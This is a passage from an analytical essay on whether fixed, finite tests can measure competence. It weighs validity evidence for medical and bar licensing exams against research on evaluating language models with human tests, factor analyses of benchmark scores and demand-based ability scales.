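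$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The Pennsylvania data imply a correlation of 0.14, which means the higher scorer is the better doctor in about 54 out of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. Even a generous correction, which raises the correlation to 0.23, increases this to only 57.

Kane would reply that the exam is meant to keep out people who lack necessary knowledge, not to rank licensed doctors. But the outcome data leave out everyone who never passes, so they can't show how well the exam does this. If we accept Kane's defence, the weak correlations don't count against the exam, but its defenders also lose their best evidence that it works.

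### Nobody relies on the exam alone

A supporter of the unmeasurability argument can point out that states also require doctors to have a degree and supervised training, and can revoke their licences later. If a fixed test could measure open-ended competence, these safeguards would be a needless expense. Wisconsin lets some lawyers skip the bar exam, and Markovic found that they were not disciplined more often than other lawyers, though Rozema found a modest benefit from requiring the exam in four other states.

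Society doesn't trust the exam alone, but this is weaker support for the unmeasurability argument than it seems. A degree and a year of hospital training make people competent as well as checking that they are. A state would want them even if it had a perfect exam, because without them hardly anyone would pass.

Safeguards other than the exam, such as supervised practice, are also finite. A supervisor sees a new doctor treat a limited number of patients and then predicts how the doctor will treat everyone else. If finite evidence could never support a claim about open-ended work, supervised practice would be as useless as the exam. Supervised practice differs from the exam in that its cases come from the work itself and nobody knows them in advance. The licensing system is therefore evidence against relying on a fixed set of artificial questions, but it gives little reason to reject finite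 evidence in general.

The supporters are right that the meaning of a pass depends partly on everything else that is usually true of the person who passed. That dependence raises the most serious doubt about using the licensing record in an argument about AI.

### Instruments made for people

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a human test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean that it had died.

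Some researchers argue that designers of a psychological or educational test must start with a theory of some human trait, write questions that should reflect it, try them on a sample of the people the test is for, and keep the questions whose results fit the theory. A score can support predictions only after this work, and only about people like those in the sample. If the test is then given to a language model, the questions may not reflect the trait as they do in people, or the trait may not be a sensible way to describe models at all.

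The condition that would license the move is measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues give the formal version:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the set of answers, $\xi$ is the trait, $g$ is the group a test-taker belongs to, and $F$ is the probability distribution of the answers. Once you know how much of the trait a test-taker has, also knowing their group should not help you predict their answers.

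One example is a statement from a personality test, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things." In a sample of 470 people, open-mindedness accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in responses. When GPT-4 took the test a hundred times, open-mindedness accounted for about 6 percent.

This example is weaker than the argument it illustrates. One model answering a hundred times is more like one person retaking a test than like a hundred people, and the variation in a single person's answers might not follow the human pattern either. GPT-4 also gave the same response every time to 18 of the 60 statements, so the analysis had to exclude them. Personality statements also have no right answers, unlike exam questions. The Spanish exam results are more relevant, because the questions that were hard for people and for models matched less closely than they would have if the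 models were simply stronger candidates.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three language models taking the same personality test tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. The models' answers did not have the structure found in people's, even where the usual reliability statistic looked acceptable. Likewise, high reliability for models on a bar exam would not show what the exam was measuring.

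Sühr and colleagues warn that a published bar exam result works as a false certificate. They cite three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for submitting cases that AI had invented. The danger is real, but nothing suggests that those lawyers trusted the software because a model had passed the bar.

### Whether the same facts hold for models

The best reply is that researchers can check whether the facts that make exams informative about people also hold for models, so nobody has to assume them. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends starting from theories of human ability, partly because people will interpret a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend. Those theories can be wrong for models, since reasoning may have different links to memory and other abilities in a model,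 and Freiesleben accepts that the theory would then have to change. But checking is easier than in psychology, because researchers can give a model many more tests than a person would agree to take.

Exams for people rely on at least three facts: abilities tend to correlate, recall is limited, and candidates have had similar training. The limit on recall applies much less to models. Like people, they recall rare facts less reliably than common ones, but they can recall a far wider range of facts than any person. Surprisingly, abilities seem to correlate more strongly in models than in people.

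Psychologists often summarise a set of tests by its *first component*, the weighted average of the scores that captures as much of the difference between test-takers as possible. If everyone who does well on one test does well on the rest, it captures nearly all of that difference. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculated the first component for language models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a similar method on a larger group of models.

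| Test-takers | Tests | Share of variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| People, in typical studies | Various | 40–60% |
| 156 models | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| 19 models | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| 8 models, March 2023 to March 2024 | 4 benchmarks | 92% |
| 7 models, April to September 2024 | 4 benchmarks | 80% |
| 4 models, September 2024 to 2025 | 4 benchmarks | 64% |

Krakauer reads the last three rows as a sign that models have begun to specialise. They may have, but four models are too few to show it, as Krakauer concedes. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would capture about 60 percent of the variance on average by chance.

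The high figures also don't mean quite the same thing for models as they would for people. Krakauer points out that models aren't independent draws from a population. Each company builds its next model to beat the last one, early models were bad at everything, and developers tune models to the benchmarks in the table. The models also learn from overlapping text, so the third fact, similar training, applies to them too. This makes their scores rise together and may give them the same blind spots.

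In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate models' ability from their size. The thesis used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles, such as counting objects and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between two sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size could predict. So even among models of about the same size, those that do well on one set tend to do well on the others.

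Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor others have found is a stand-in for size. The thesis's results only partly support this. In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the puzzle sets had in common. In Kearns's preferred analysis, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. But that analysis both allowed size to affect abilities and rescaled the scores to follow an S-shaped curve. Rescaling alone gave 41, 37 and 14 percent, so adding size barely changed the split. The dominant factor seems to have come mostly from treating percentages as if each point were worth the same.

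### Predicting success on unseen tasks

The number of factors matters less to the unmeasurability argument than whether scores on some tasks predict success on others. Kearns tested this by hiding one set of puzzles at a time and estimating each model's abilities from the other 18 sets. Kearns then used the weakest 80 percent of models to learn how those abilities related to scores on the hidden set, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20 percent.

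The average squared error was 1.156 with Kearns's method, 1.473 with a rival method of extracting abilities, and 3.561 with size alone. Kearns's method had lower error than the rival method on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.637$), and about 70 percent of it came from a single set. The gap between either method and size alone matters more here. Scores on some puzzles revealed a lot about scores on others, and the relationship learned from weak models was somewhat useful for strong ones. Still, the hidden puzzles weren't entirely new, since the weaker models had taken them, and they were multiple-choice like the rest.

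In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and co-authors instead wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

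A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on questions where no other demand is higher. A model with an ability of 2 in logic will probably fail a question that demands 4, and the gap between the two levels gives a reason for the failure. Sühr and colleagues leave open how to build a measure when models change too quickly to form a stable population. This calculation addresses that problem directly because it uses only the model's own answers.

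Zhou and colleagues then trained a program to predict, from a question's demands, whether a given model would answer it correctly. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Questions being predicted | Average across 15 models |
|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 |
| From tasks held back | 0.81 |
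| From whole benchmarks held back | 0.75 |

These figures aren't comparable with the 54 pairs in 100 for doctors, because they come from ranking questions for one model rather than ranking test-takers. But they are evidence of carry-over to tasks the program had not seen. Its stated probabilities also stayed fairly accurate on held-back benchmarks, where they were off by an average of about four percentage points.

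Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in Nature, puts the method's accuracy on new tasks at about 88 percent for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the questions correctly in the 2025 preprint, so a baseline that always predicted success would have been right 71 percent of the time. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the preprint, the same baseline would have been right 84 percent of the time.

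Predictions for held-back benchmarks weakened most for reasoning models like o1, and today's leading models are their descendants. The paper attributes this to a shortage of very hard questions, which newer benchmarks could fix. A harder problem is that every question came from a text benchmark. Few of the questions concern other people's minds, and hardly any involve acting over time. The scales can't be used to predict failures at tasks no benchmark includes, such as noticing that a client has left out the important part of the story.

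Researchers have partly justified assuming that performance carries over from one text question to another, so the claim that nobody is entitled to assume carry-over is too strong if it means that nobody could ever justify it. They have not justified assuming that performance carries over from questions to work. Wu and colleagues found no significant link between models' scores on medical exam questions and the safety of their advice.

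### Two tempting inferences

When an AI system passes the bar exam, people often draw one of two quick conclusions. Some decide that the exam must be worthless as a test of people, since the AI passed and yet can't do a lawyer's job. Others decide that the AI is qualified, since the exam is a good test of people.

Both ignore the fact that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores for some population. A rule for updating odds makes this concrete:

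$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{competent})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not competent})}$$

Suppose that 80 percent of law graduates are competent, and that competent graduates pass the exam 95 percent of the time and the others 30 percent. A pass then multiplies the odds that a graduate is competent by 95/30, or about 3.2, which raises the chance from 80 to 93 percent. Now suppose that only 20 percent of AI systems could do the job, but that every system passes. A pass then leaves the chance that a system is competent at 20 percent, because competent and incompetent systems pass at the same rate.

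How well the exam tests graduates doesn't depend on how AI systems perform, so AI systems passing it can't make it worthless for people. Similarly, a cardiologist can learn something about a patient's heart by timing the patient on a flight of stairs, even though a lift would reach the top faster than any patient.

AI could still give a state reason to change its exam by changing what lawyers need to know. If every lawyer has software that recalls the rules of evidence, safe practice may no longer require memorizing them. The state would need a new practice analysis to establish that, because the software's exam score doesn't show what safe practice requires.

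The same calculation defeats the conclusion that a pass qualifies the AI, because the 95 and 30 percent come from human candidates and an AI system needs its own figures. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) adds that even good evidence about a model may not support conclusions about the work it is used for. A company may test a model on legal questions, build a research tool around it, and have lawyers review the tool's memos, but ultimately care about what happens to clients. Each stage can have a sound study without the studies together supporting a conclusion about clients, because one study may measure something different from what the next takes as its starting point. Sellers of legal research tools advertised that the tools' design kept them free of invented material, but a later evaluation found such errors in more than 17 percent of queries.

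More questions of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Reynolds borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who noticed that the same observations always fit several rival generalisations. A perfect score on a legal benchmark is equally consistent with the claim that a model can reason about law and the claim that it can answer legal questions when someone supplies the relevant text. The claims differ only on tasks the benchmark doesn't contain, such as finding out whether a court has since overruled a case.

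Kane's point that a fail is better evidence than a pass is one part of the human interpretation that transfers fairly well to AI systems. A program that lacks knowledge required for safe practice puts patients at risk, as a doctor would, unless it reliably looks that knowledge up. An exam can therefore give a reason to reject an AI system even where it can't give a sufficient reason to accept one.

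### A pass mark and a quantity

A licence is a yes-or-no decision about one profession. The unmeasurability argument is about how much general capability a system has, which is harder to establish, so success in licensing would not guarantee success in measuring general capability.

A pass-or-fail decision needs accuracy only near the pass mark. An examiner can be very sure that someone far below it should fail without knowing exactly how far below they are. Measuring how competent someone is requires questions at every level of difficulty. Even then, the percentage of right answers is not an adequate measure, because it depends on the questions as much as on the test-taker. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90 percent on one reasoning test and below 15 percent on a more demanding one.

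The general scales are an attempt to measure how much ability a model has. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62 percent of one group of science questions correctly, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Padding the group with repeats of the hardest questions would lower the percentage to below 40 but leave the estimated ability at 4.3.

The ability score of 4.3 is the level at which the model fails half the time, so it isn't a pass mark. If success follows an S-shaped curve that falls from 50 percent at level 4.3 to 12 percent at level 5.3, the model would reach 99 percent success only on questions at about level 2.0 or below. A hospital would have to decide what failure rate it could accept before it could use the ability score to judge safety.

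Eighteen ability scores also can't be combined into a single measure of general capability until someone chooses how to weight them. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average of all the questions therefore counts an improvement in law nearly six times as much as the same improvement in chemistry, though nobody has argued that law is six times as important to intelligence.

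Bar examiners face the same weighting problem, and their committee of lawyers settled it by judgment. The committee's weights are open to dispute, but they were chosen for a known job, whereas a general-purpose system has no job until someone gives it one. The unmeasurability argument is strongest for such systems, and the licensing record neither supports nor undercuts it there, because no licensing exam has ever tried to measure competence at everything.

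### What is left of the argument

The licensing record supports the claim that no fixed, finite test can measure an AI system's capability by itself, but not the stronger claim that no score on such a test can measure it at all. Evidence that ability carries over from the questions to the work has to come from outside the test. For doctors, it came from linking exam scores to records of patient deaths.

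With that evidence, a test may be enough to support a limited claim. Someone has to define the range of tasks, say how often each kind comes up, and draw the test questions by a rule that reflects both. Someone also has to observe how systems with different scores perform on a sample of the real work. A statement such as "systems that score above this level make serious errors in fewer than 2 percent of referral letters at clinics like these" could then be well supported, although no one could list every letter in advance.

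When licensing exams are used to test AI, their being fixed is a bigger problem than their being finite. Medical students in 2026 learn in much the same way as those of 2006, so an old study linking scores to outcomes is still somewhat useful. But an AI company can train its next model on questions like those in the exam, which raises the score without necessarily improving the work, so scores may no longer predict outcomes as they did before. Examiners would need new questions and new outcome data for each generation of models.

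A clinic that must try a system on a sample of its own cases anyway could skip the exam and rely on the sample. Reynolds similarly argues that a study of the real work may make a benchmark unnecessary. This is probably right for a single clinic with enough cases. An exam is more useful where real cases are scarce, slow to judge or dangerous to get wrong, and for deciding which of thirty systems to try.

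A defender of the original argument can still object, correctly, that naming a range of tasks gives up the generality that was in dispute. The same limit applies to people, since a medical licence is not evidence that its holder can draft a will.
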